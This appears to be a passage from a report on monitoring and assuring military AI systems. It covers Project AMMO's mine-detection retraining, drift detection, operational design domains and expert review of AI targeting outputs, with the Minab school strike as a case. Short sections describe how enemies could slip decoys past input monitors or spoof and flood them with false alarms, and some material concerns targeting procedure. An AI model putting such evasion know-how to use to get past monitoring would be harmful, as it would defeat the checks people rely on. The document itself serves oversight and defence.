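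A supplier that runs an AI system may control both the model and the evidence about it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in external AI as in its own, and warns that its teams may have to arrange extra assurance work if a supplier's evidence is inadequate. Suppose a supplier reports that 6% of flags are wrong, but counts a flag as wrong only if a customer complained about it. The ministry's team could check a random sample of flags itself and compare the error rates, provided the contract gives it access to the outputs. Foreign export controls may also restrict how the team can use the data, so the ministry recommends assessing the controls on data as well as those on algorithms and models.

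### Project AMMO

The US Navy has built a data-return system for use underwater. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*, Captain Jon Haase, a Navy programme manager, says that communication is limited in the ocean and sensors struggle to gather detailed information. Underwater drones search the seabed with sonar and cameras, and AI models pick out objects that may be mines. A model trained to recognise mines on sand may do badly over rocks or debris.

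In 2022, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). Verdict reports that they wanted to address concerns that the recognition models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. According to ExecutiveBiz, five software companies received agreements to build prototypes, while developers such as Northrop Grumman and SeeByte worked on the models themselves.

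Public descriptions suggest that the Navy updates its drones' models in a repeating cycle. A drone collects sonar data and images, and sailors review images to clear shipping lanes or enemy waters. Monitoring software turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a supplier's account, explains that developers can display the embeddings as clusters, compare new data with the training data and receive alerts about inconsistencies. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, clustering also helps developers identify new targets faster. Developers retrain the model, and a tool described in the unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* compresses it to run on small, low-power computers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy can then send the model to a surfaced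 drone without lifting the drone out of the water.

During an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. Domino Data Lab, the supplier, reports a longer time for this process in *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* than in *Mean time to effect* (2026).

| Account | Retraining | Deployment to the drones |
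|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, citing the project's leader | Not given | From six months to under a week |
| ExecutiveBiz, on the 2023 exercise | 97% less time to update models | Included in the 97% |
| Domino Data Lab, case study | From 12 months to two weeks | From six months to two weeks |
| Domino, August 2026 | From 12 months to six days | From six months to six days |

A 97% cut in deployment time from six months leaves five or six days, so most of the figures roughly agree. The two-week figure would be a cut of about 92%. The differences may reflect different stages of the project or different definitions of when an update begins.

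The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that began to extend the project beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, when the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, quotes a Domino executive's claim that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. The Navy did not immediately comment.

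These figures measure speed. Bloomberg also cites a defence official who credits the technology with halving the time needed to search the seabed, shortening missions by two days and reducing the number of sailors needed by ten. None of the figures measures how many mines the models miss or how many fish traps they mistake for mines. Fast retraining is valuable when the new labels are right, but it can also put a model trained on wrong labels on the drones in six days.

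Obtaining those labels could easily take longer than retraining. If it takes 30 days for a diver to confirm that an unfamiliar object is a mine, a six-day update will arrive at least 36 days after the drone first saw it. If sailors check only the objects the model has flagged, a missed mine can stay hidden until another search finds it or a ship sets it off. The Navy could measure this risk by laying dummy mines at known positions and sending the drones past them.

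### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

AMMO's alerts depend on comparing images, which requires no knowledge of what was really on the seabed. Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled outputs.

The simplest way to estimate how many outputs are wrong is to average the model's confidence scores. If the scores are well calibrated, an average of 90% means that about 10% of the outputs are wrong. This takes almost no extra work and covers every output.

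Estimating the error rate from a model's average confidence can fail badly when conditions change. Suppose that after the unit's move north, the vehicle detector produces 1,000 flags over farmland, 600 over woodland and 400 over snow. Its average confidence is 95% over farmland and 80% over woodland, which matches its accuracy there. Its average confidence is also 80% over snow, but only 40% of those flags are right. The overall average confidence is 87.5%, which implies an error rate of 12.5%. The actual error rate is 20.5%, which is above the unacceptable level of 20%.

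A related method adjusts for scores that are generally too high or too low. Engineers use labelled test data to choose a threshold so that the share of outputs scoring above it equals the share that were correct. If 90% of test flags were correct and 90% scored above 0.7, they use 0.7 as the threshold. If only 80% of flags in the field score above 0.7, they estimate that 80% are correct. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the relationship between high scores and correct answers has to be the same in the field as in testing. That relationship breaks down over snow, where the detector gives high scores to wrong answers.

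Disagreement between models shows the minimum number of errors they have made. Suppose two detectors decide whether each of 1,000 images contains a vehicle, and they disagree on 150. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 150 errors between them, and at least one has an error rate of 7.5% or more. This calculation needs no assumption about calibration or drift. It doesn't give a maximum, because the models may agree on a wrong answer. For example, two detectors trained on the same images could both mistake every inflatable launcher for a vehicle without ever disagreeing.

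A second model can judge a language model's summaries by comparing each claim with the source reports. The judge can also drift, so it needs checking. As with a fallible analyst, a team can measure how often the judge wrongly accepts and rejects claims and correct the results for those errors, as long as the error rates hold for the new material.

No method based only on images and scores can catch every failure. If farmers' white pickup trucks begin to carry mortar teams, the photographs will look the same, so accuracy estimates made without labels won't change. A second model trained on the older images will probably agree with the first. Only evidence from outside the photographs, such as a patrol report, can reveal the change.

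Estimates made without labels are still useful between checks and for deciding where to send analysts first. The team can test them against its random sample. If average confidence implies that 12.5% of flags are wrong but analysts find that 21 of 102 are wrong (about 21%), the team should act on the analysts' figure and stop relying on the confidence scores until someone has recalibrated them for the new conditions.

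## Monitoring the operating environment

The vehicle detector's team waits about a day for ground truth, but a drone operator can see snow as soon as it appears on the screen. If the detector's approved conditions exclude snow, the operator can tell that the detector is operating outside them before anyone checks its flags. In the earlier example, 60% of its flags over snow were wrong. A unit that watches the weather can react on the first morning of snow, when the latest error rate still comes from the previous day's snow-free fields.

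The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the approved operational design domain (ODD) clearly, test the AI at the ODD's boundaries and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them. Monitoring then has to establish whether the system is operating inside the ODD. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to AI testing software, describes such changes as a planning assumption for systems with long service lives and lists worn sensors and new missions among the causes.

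### Writing an ODD that people can check

An ODD of "temperate farmland in summer" is too open to interpretation. The table shows a version that a drone unit could check. The limits in it are invented.

| Condition | Approved range | How the unit checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Farmland marked on an approved map | Satellite navigation |
| Altitude | 800 to 1,500 metres above the ground | Altimeter and terrain map |
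| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Clock, position and image brightness |
| Weather | No snow on the ground, visibility over 5 km | Weather report and a person looking at the footage |
| Sensor | Approved camera, lens and settings | Equipment log |
| Target classes | Vehicle types in the test data | Intelligence reports and analysts' judgement |
| Jamming | Stable navigation and video signals | Signal readings and the operator's judgement |

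Instruments can check place and altitude every second. A thermometer can show that snow is possible, but somebody has to look at the ground to see whether it is there. Signal readings can show that a link is failing, but the operator has to judge whether the cause is enemy interference, a hill or a loose antenna. Target classes are the hardest to check, because no instrument shows that the enemy has fielded a new launcher. Conditions that are each within the limits can also cause trouble in combination. For example, a low sun and wet fields may together produce glare that never appeared in the test images.

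*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ODD for a camera system that looks for small drones entering a protected area. The ODD covers drones with two or four rotors, between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, from 6 am to 10 pm, in light ranging from sunny to slightly cloudy. The engineers then translated conditions like these into limits on the image. For example, an intruder should cover between 20 and 400 square pixels, and the average brightness should stay within a set range, which software can check on every frame. Distant aeroplanes look like small drones, so the engineers suggested forbidding installation near airports, which makes the confusion rare without monitoring.

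A system can be inside its written ODD and still receive unfamiliar images. In the original data that Belcaid and colleagues used, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the picture, although the ODD allowed them anywhere. The engineers corrected this by creating images with the drones in other positions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, describes the wider problem that the boundaries engineers set for a system don't always match those that matter in its data. A field covered in white plastic sheeting is snow-free farmland on the map, but the vehicle detector may respond to it as it would to snow. It therefore makes sense to monitor both the written conditions and the images.

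### How a statistical test detects changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements and finds the largest gap between them. DataEval gives the formula as

KS = sup |F(z) − F_ref(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of new measurements at or below a value z, F_ref(z) is the same share in the reference set, and "sup" means the largest difference across all values of z.

Suppose the team measures the average brightness of ten images from its approved test data and ten from this morning's flight, on a scale from 0 to 100:

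- Approved images: 31, 35, 38, 42, 44, 47, 51, 55, 58, 63
- New images: 52, 59, 61, 66, 70, 72, 75, 79, 84, 90

Nine of the ten approved images (0.9) have a brightness of 58 or less, but only one of the ten new images (0.1) does. The test uses the gap between these proportions, 0.8, because no other brightness value gives a larger one. If the two sets came from the same conditions, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The team therefore has good evidence that the images have become brighter, but it doesn't yet know whether the detector is making more mistakes.

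Brightness alone won't reveal a new type of terrain or vehicle. DataEval can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent images in Project AMMO. It tests each number separately, so false alarms build up as they do when a team repeats a test every day. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 numbers and a 5% risk, each test raises an alarm only if its result is below 0.25%. The brightness result, at about 0.21%, would still raise an alarm.

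Sample size also affects the result. With ten images in each set, even a gap of 0.6 narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.02 is significant, and a slightly lower sun could cause that. The test assumes independent images, so using ten consecutive frames of one bright field would exaggerate the evidence for a difference between the sets.

DataEval offers several alternatives, including the last three in this table.

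| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One measurement at a time | Misses changes in how measurements combine |
| Population Stability Index | The share of values in each of several ranges | Many false alarms with small batches |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | All the measurements together, using a formula for similarity | Depends on the choice of formula |
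| Domain classifier | Whether a second model can tell new inputs from old | Needs enough images to train the second model |
| Model uncertainty | How unsure the model is about its outputs | Misses confident mistakes |

Singh also tested how well some of these methods detect a real change, gradually raising the ages in the census data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and a domain classifier on up to 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, with its default settings, detected almost nothing. But Singh changed only one column of the data, which favours a test that examines each column separately. Snow changes many properties of an image at once, so the ranking could differ for a drone.

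### When the correct answer changes but the inputs don't

Tests of the inputs cannot detect a change like the one in which farmers' white pickup trucks begin to carry mortar teams.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured this blind spot on artificial streams of 20,000 records, each with a change halfway through. A domain classifier detected changed inputs within 1,000 records, but when only the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed, it missed the change in every run. Detectors that track a model's errors raised alarms after either kind of change, but didn't indicate which had occurred.

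Running both kinds of monitor helps separate the causes. In *WATCH*, an alarm from both the performance monitor and the input monitor suggests an extreme change in the inputs, while an alarm from the performance monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and answers has changed. For the vehicle detector, a rising error rate in snow would suggest a problem with the images. A rising error rate in familiar conditions would be a reason to check whether the enemy is doing something differently.

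The performance monitor still has to wait for ground truth. Oda also built a monitor that tracks both kinds of change, and tested it with the correct labels delayed by 1,000 and then 2,000 records. The monitor took 2,300 and then 3,300 records to detect a changed relation, up from 1,300 without the delay, but it detected changed inputs as fast as before. It made no false alarms in 40 runs, but this was its inventor's own test on mostly synthetic data, and a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with the result. The monitor also has a separate output for cases where old and new inputs barely overlap. For example, if a unit moves from green farmland to desert, it has no comparable images from before the move, so the data can't show whether the relation has changed.

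### How well alarms predict a loss of accuracy

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three models to classify aerial photographs by type of scene, then tested them on photographs from two other collections. All three lost accuracy on both. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

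The researchers then applied statistical tests to batches of 16, 32 and 64 photographs from the new collections. A close relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change consistently even with batches of 16, but others needed larger batches. Methods that judged each photograph separately did much worse. To catch 95% of the photographs from the new collection, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

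This is the closest of these experiments to drone footage, but it doesn't show how far to trust an alarm. Almansour and Tonguz did not report how often the batch tests raised alarms on unchanged photographs. Every change they tested reduced accuracy, so their results also don't show whether the tests can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three changes known to reduce a model's accuracy. The table shows how often five of the methods detected the problem from 50 examples.

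| Method | Heart-disease records from other hospitals | Newly collected everyday photographs | Tissue images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, with a learned formula | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| H-divergence | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M, the researchers' own method | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The researchers set the tests to accept a 10% risk of false alarms, so raising an alarm at random one time in ten would have beaten the first three methods on the everyday photographs. These photographs differed only subtly from the training set, yet the model did worse on them. Detectron and D3M measure disagreement between versions of the model instead of differences between images. D3M makes many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and raises an alarm if the greatest disagreement between them is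 unusually high compared with that on familiar data. Its results varied widely between runs on the heart-disease records, so the 69% is a rough figure.

The same researchers also studied a harmless change. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and tested it on records from later half-years. The records changed over time, but the model's accuracy hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, accuracy clearly dropped and all the methods detected the change.

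### Using an alarm to start checks

If many input changes are harmless, a busy headquarters may reasonably ask why it should monitor inputs at all. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also reports experiments on income and hospital data in which inputs changed without harming performance. In one of Oda's experiments, retraining a model after such a change used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a change as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level, which a test of brightness can't measure.

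But a team can respond to an alarm with extra checks instead of retraining or withdrawing the model. Suppose the vehicle detector's inputs change 50 times a year, and ten of those changes are harmful. A test that catches nine of the harmful changes and also reacts to half of the harmless ones will raise 29 alarms, 20 of them unnecessary. Withdrawing the detector each time would be very disruptive. Having analysts check 102 extra flags after each alarm would add 2,958 checks to the 37,230 the team already makes each year, an increase of about 8%. The team still needs its regular random sample to catch the tenth harmful change.

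While the team waits for ground truth, it can use old data to estimate how much the model's performance has dropped. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the observed change on data with known labels. The vehicle detector's team could darken its labelled test images to match this week's footage and count the extra errors. It would first have to find out whether the weather or a faulty camera setting had darkened the footage, since it could repair a faulty setting. In experiments with simulated faults, separating these two kinds of cause generally improved the estimates.

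Extra checks are a sensible response to a statistical alarm while the system is still within its ODD. They aren't enough if the detector is flying over snow and its approval excludes snow. The unit then already knows it lacks evidence of acceptable performance, so people should confirm every flag or the unit should switch to its fallback.

### Deception that keeps the inputs normal

Snow changes the whole landscape, but an enemy can disguise a few objects and leave everything else alone. Suppose six of 10,000 image sections contain launchers disguised as farm sheds. The disguise can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap by at most 6/10,000, or 0.0006. The test needs a gap of about 0.02 to raise an alarm, so it will almost certainly miss the launchers. A method that checked each image separately would have a better chance in principle, but the methods that Almansour and Tonguz tested were poor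 at detecting even changes that nobody was trying to hide.

The Australian Army Research Centre warns that operational data may be deliberately adversarial. The UK Ministry of Defence requires assurance of how an AI behaves if it leaves its ODD, and notes that enemy action may cause this. It asks teams to consider carefully whether the system should then stop safely or keep operating. These measures help against smoke or jamming, which push a system outside its approved conditions. But a good decoy in a sunny field on an approved map breaks none of the conditions in the table, except perhaps the one on target classes.

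Enemies can also interfere with the monitoring. If they feed a drone false satellite signals, its navigation may show it over approved farmland when it is somewhere else. Comparing the satellite position with landmarks in the footage could expose this. They could also set off harmless alarms on purpose, for example by lighting smoky fires every morning until the headquarters stops responding. *Measuring Robustness*, from the same AI ethics tool as *Measuring Reliability*, recommends testing systems against spoofing and conflicting signals. These tests could include the monitors. None of the experiments above involved an enemy trying to avoid detection, so their detection rates are probably higher than they would be in a war.

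### A "contextually appropriate rate"

How often to check the environment depends on how quickly it can change and how long the unit can tolerate being outside the ODD. If the operator of a drone flying at 100 km/h checks for snow every ten minutes, the drone could collect about 17 kilometres of unsuitable footage before anyone notices. If the unit will tolerate two minutes outside the ODD and needs 30 seconds to react, it has to check at least every 90 seconds.

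A statistical test may be too slow to catch sudden changes. If the drone provides one sufficiently different image every ten seconds, a batch of 64 takes almost 11 minutes to fill, and a batch of 16 takes nearly three. The calculation is rarely the main delay. Almansour and Tonguz's single-image methods took less than four milliseconds per image, though on a more powerful processor than many drones carry. The drone's instruments and operator should therefore watch for sudden changes, while batch tests look for slower ones, such as a camera losing focus. The team also needs a separate reference set for each type of approved terrain, or every flight from pasture to ploughed land will raise an alarm.

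A camera at the gate of a base needs a different schedule. Its position and height are fixed, so staff can check them at installation and after maintenance. Light changes every day, so software can check each frame's brightness against the approved range. Dirt on the lens, growing leaves and new buildings change the view slowly enough for a weekly comparison, preferably with images from the same season, because comparing January with July would raise an alarm every year. Snow can arrive overnight, so the guards should be told to report it immediately.

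## Designing an expert check for a high-stakes output

Weather reports and error rates help a headquarters decide whether to use the vehicle detector this week, but they can't show whether a particular flagged object is a rocket launcher or a grain trailer. If the headquarters fires a missile at the object and a patrol later finds that it was a trailer, the monitoring team will record one more wrong flag, and the error rate will barely change.

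The main argument for having an expert check a flag before anyone acts on it is that a correct strike doesn't make up for a wrong one. With supply routes, by contrast, time saved on good routes can make up for a bad one. A wrong flag also rarely looks wrong, because the detector draws the same box around a trailer as around a launcher. And people have to answer for the strike, so they need a real chance to discover that the flag behind it is wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that humans, as "unique moral agents", remain responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI, although the operator doesn't carry that responsibility alone.

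But analysts make mistakes too. If the detector is more accurate than the analyst, letting the analyst overrule it based on the same image could add more errors than it removes. A check helps only if the expert has evidence or knowledge that the system lacked.

### What the expert has to add

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 168, based on UN and Iranian figures. Critics quickly blamed AI, but later accounts put more of the blame on people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who think the site was probably on a target list that American staff had compiled over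 decades. Reviewers would normally have checked the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Recent satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older photographs had little reason to doubt the record.

An analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI decided to attack the school.

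More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. If these accounts are right, a truthful "yes" would explain very little. A more useful question would be what the reviewers could see that wasn't already in the database.

Suppose an AI tool produces 100 wrong outputs, 60 because its records are out of date and 40 because it misread an image. An expert with the same records might catch 30 of the misread images but none of the errors from old records, a catch rate of 30%. If photographs taken that morning let the same expert also catch 50 of the 60 errors from old records, the catch rate would rise to 80% without any change in the expert's skill.

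Knowledge can make a similar difference. If the detector misclassifies a grain trailer with high confidence, an analyst who grew up on a farm might recognise the trailer and catch an error that a colleague from the city would miss.

### How many errors get through

The table applies those two catch rates to 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. In both cases the expert also rejects 5% of the correct outputs. All of these rates are assumptions, and measured catch rates vary widely.

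| Result | 80% catch rate | 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 20 | 70 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Correct outputs approved | 855 | 855 |
| All outputs approved | 875 | 925 |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |

In general, if e is the error rate before the check, c the catch rate and a the share of correct outputs that the expert rejects, then

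share of approved outputs that are wrong = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

Even the better check leaves a serious risk. If a commander acts on 50 approved outputs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 69%. At the 30% catch rate, the chance is about 98%, only slightly below the 99.5% with no check.

A second expert with the same catch rate would cut the share of wrong outputs from 2.3% to about 0.5%, but only if the two experts miss different errors. Two analysts with the same outdated record will probably approve the same school. Giving one analyst a new photograph may help more than adding a second analyst.

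Wrong rejections also do harm, because some of the 45 correct outputs rejected might identify launchers that later fire. At the 80% catch rate, the check stops 80 errors and rejects 45 correct outputs. Leaving aside the analysts' time, the check is worthwhile if a wrong output does at least 0.56 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. At the 30% catch rate, a wrong output has to do at least 1.5 times as much harm.

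As the AI improves, an expert check stops fewer errors for each correct output it rejects. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, an expert with the 80% catch rate would stop eight errors in 1,000 outputs and reject about 50 correct ones. For the check to be worthwhile, a wrong output would then have to do at least six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A strike on a school would easily meet that threshold, but a supply route that wastes some fuel would not. A headquarters can reduce the harm from wrong rejections by sending rejected outputs for a second look instead of discarding them.

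### Which decisions qualify

Paragraph 180 of JSP 936 doesn't define "important/risky", but elsewhere the Ministry of Defence singles out two uses of AI: "kinetic effects", which mainly means weapons, and "novel and contentious applications". These categories are a starting point, but they leave out an intelligence summary that leads to a convoy taking a mined road. A practical rule would cover any output that could affect a decision if an error in it could kill someone, or commit forces, before anyone could correct it. An expert wouldn't need to check the summary's weather section, for example, if the commander would cross a bridge whatever the forecast.

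The US military has long had a similar check for potential targets, called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 230-page manual, *Target Development Standards* (2016), sets out the detailed rules. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". American commands may now use newer versions, but the published rules are still a useful model.

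The manual lets commanders skip vetting but advises strongly against it. Two years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) recommended vetting more selectively, for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. Its reason was that if intelligence agencies vetted every target, they would have too little time for the most doubtful ones.

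That approach is weak because someone has to suspect a mistake before the check that might reveal it. A site listed in the database as a naval base looks like a safe choice until someone notices that it has a playground. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the school in Minab, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the rule instead depends on the harm a mistake would do, no one has to suspect a mistake first, because anyone can see in advance that a strike could kill people.

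The age of the evidence can also trigger a check. Under the 2016 manual, each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a target may be. When the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list, and analysts should vet it again before it goes back on. A similar limit would suit AI outputs. An expert might approve an AI's flag on a parked launcher at dawn, but by noon a bus may be parked there instead.

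### Who counts as a relevant expert

The American targeting process separates two questions that need different experts, since a lawyer who knows when a strike on a launcher is lawful may not be able to tell a launcher from a trailer. In vetting, intelligence analysts judge whether a target matches the description in its file. In validation, a senior officer decides whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, with a legal adviser making a recommendation on the law.

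The right expert to check an AI output therefore depends on what could be wrong with it. An imagery analyst who knows the region's farm machinery is a good choice for checking the vehicle detector's flags. A translated radio message needs someone who speaks the dialect, and a supply plan needs a transport officer who knows what the roads are like in March. Seniority doesn't replace this knowledge, so a general who can decide whether to accept the risk of a wrong flag may still be worse than a corporal at spotting one.

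American agencies can vote in four ways when they vet a target: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency must abstain if it lacks expertise on that type of target or intelligence to check it, and must give that reason with its vote. An expert reviewing AI outputs should also be able to abstain. Otherwise, an analyst who can't tell what is under a tarpaulin will probably approve the AI's flag, and the commander will mistake a lack of evidence for agreement.

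Expertise also goes out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3505.01A* (2009), which newer editions have since replaced, required staff who measure coordinates for guided weapons to be trained and certified, and to keep demonstrating their proficiency. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has since been amended to require annual training in the standards for analysts. A unit could likewise test its reviewers regularly on images with known answers, including some of vehicles that the enemy has only recently fielded.

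### Independence and the order of judgement

The detector's developers can explain how the software behaves, but someone else should make the final judgement on the image. An engineer from the supplier may understand better than anyone why the software gave a flag a low score, but may never have seen a launcher, and the engineer's company has an interest in the flag being right.

It is harder to protect the expert from the commander's deadline, since both usually work in the same headquarters. American vetting votes normally come from outside the command that wants the strike, from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two other national agencies. Voters must judge only whether the description is accurate and leave concerns about the strike itself to validation. A command that wants a faster answer must explain what will happen in the time it has left, not just cite "operational necessity".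 A small unit can't send every flag to Washington or London, but it could ask an analyst at another base, who won't hear the commander asking for an answer.

Whether the expert sees the AI's answer first affects how independent the check is. An analyst who labels an image "trailer" before seeing the detector's label is giving a second opinion. If the label "launcher" is already on the screen, the analyst may look mainly for features that fit it, which is an example of automation bias.

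Judging first takes longer, though, and it can waste useful information, since the detector may have picked out a faint track under the trees that the analyst would never find unaided. Often the best compromise is for the analyst to record a first judgement, then see the label and have the chance to change the judgement, giving a reason. The unit keeps both judgements. If analysts change their minds in favour of the detector 50 times in a month and later evidence shows that it was wrong in 30 of those cases, the label is doing more harm than good.

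This works less well for a plan, because nobody has time to write a complete supply plan just to compare it with the AI's. But before opening the AI's plan, a transport officer can spend ten minutes writing down what any acceptable plan has to do, such as avoid the weak bridge and deliver fuel before dark.

### Alternative sources, time and authority

In paragraph 42 of JSP 936, the ministry advises identifying alternative sources of information, which can become a routine step in an expert check. For each type of output, the unit would list in advance the sources that could prove it wrong. For a building, these might include a recent photograph, a local map and an internet search. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings found the school in Minab. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target data automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send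 any anomalies to a person. This would give the reviewer something new to look at for little extra work.

The origin of each source matters because two reports can repeat the same mistake. If an analyst checks a target file against a map that another office drew from the same database, the two will agree even if the database entry is out of date.

The time an expert needs depends on how long it takes to consult those sources. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow ten working days for a routine vetting response and 48 hours for an urgent one, and suggest about 20 targets per session. Experts can respond faster, but they can't complete this vetting in ten seconds. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a case study in the AI ethics tool that the ministry's science laboratory helped to develop, describes a fictional commander who is short of time and orders a strike that an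 AI recommended. The data on civilian movements are wrong, and many people die. The case study suggests that the software could have required extra validation before recommending the strike and offered other courses of action.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe the risk of "nominal" human control, where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, but the person lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens. Both work at the same laboratory, though their paper isn't official policy. They draw on six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO research, including freedom of choice, time to decide and the ability to predict what the system will do. A reviewer with ten seconds, no map and no way to reject a flag would score badly on nearly all of them.

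A sensible middle course between advice and a veto is for an expert's rejection to stop the action unless a named commander overrules it in writing. Under the 2018 American doctrine, a vetting response is meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and doesn't restrict the commander's authority to strike. This keeps responsibility with the commander, who may know that a launcher is about to fire when the analyst knows only that the image is blurred. However, a commander in a hurry can ignore the analyst without anyone noticing. A veto would prevent that, but a cautious analyst could then block an urgent strike, and the commander could blame the analyst for the consequences.

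The check also needs a rule for when an expert doesn't respond. American commands are not allowed to record a missing vote as an abstention. They have to document their attempts to get it and tell the person who approves the target that no response arrived. By default, no one should act on an AI output until an expert has approved it. Otherwise, outputs will go through unchecked on the busiest days, when the queue is long.

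The record should include the expert's name, both judgements, the sources consulted, the reasons and any decision to overrule. An American agency that disagrees with a target's description has to explain why, and the vote goes into the target database. According to *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, another card in the ethics tool, organisations should be able to trace decisions back to the people responsible. Reasons are also useful well before any inquiry, since the next shift can learn what to look for from a note such as "rejected because the wheels are too far apart for a launcher", but little from "rejected" alone.

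### Checking a summary claim by claim

A language model's summary needs a different routine, because one page may contain 25 claims and the reader can't tell from the prose which ones are weak. In the earlier example, a model summarised 12 reports about a bridge. Suppose a commander wants to send tanks across the bridge tonight.

Before reading the summary, the expert writes down the questions on which the crossing depends. Can the bridge carry tanks? Is the approach mined? Where is the enemy? Then the expert opens the source behind each claim that bears on those questions, and searches the 12 reports for anything relevant that the summary omits. The results might look like this:

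| Summary | What the expert finds in the reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The approach road is free of mines | The cited report is about another road | Unsupported |
| Two military trucks are on the far bank | A patrol saw two trucks that were "possibly military" | Overstated |
| Two sources place the nearest enemy tanks 30 km away | Both repeat a single drone sighting | One source, not two |
| The river is 80 metres wide | An engineer measured it | Supported |
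| No mention of a load limit | An engineer warned that the bridge can't carry tanks | Essential fact missing |

Three of the four claims have problems, but the most dangerous mistake is the omission, which an expert who checked only the written claims would have missed.

The expert should return the summary with these verdicts instead of quietly correcting it. American vetters may not change the intelligence on a target during a vetting session. The same rule would help here, because silent corrections hide the model's errors from the team that monitors it.

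A summary can also be faithful to all 12 reports the model received and still be wrong because a thirteenth was missing. Van Gelder (2019) lists use of the available sources among the five main standards for American intelligence analysis. *IC Analytic Standards* traces this standard to an act of Congress that calls for analysis based on "all sources of available intelligence". The expert therefore has to ask which databases the model searched. In Minab, the missing note was in a tool with no link to the target database, so a perfect summary of that database would still have described a military site.

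At two minutes each, checking all 25 claims takes 50 minutes, while checking the six that affect the decision takes 12, plus the time to look for omissions. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among those six is about 11%. An expert who catches 80% of errors would reduce that chance to 2.4%. The other 19 claims stay unchecked, so the approval should list the claims it covers. Otherwise another headquarters may reuse the summary for a decision that depends on a claim nobody examined.

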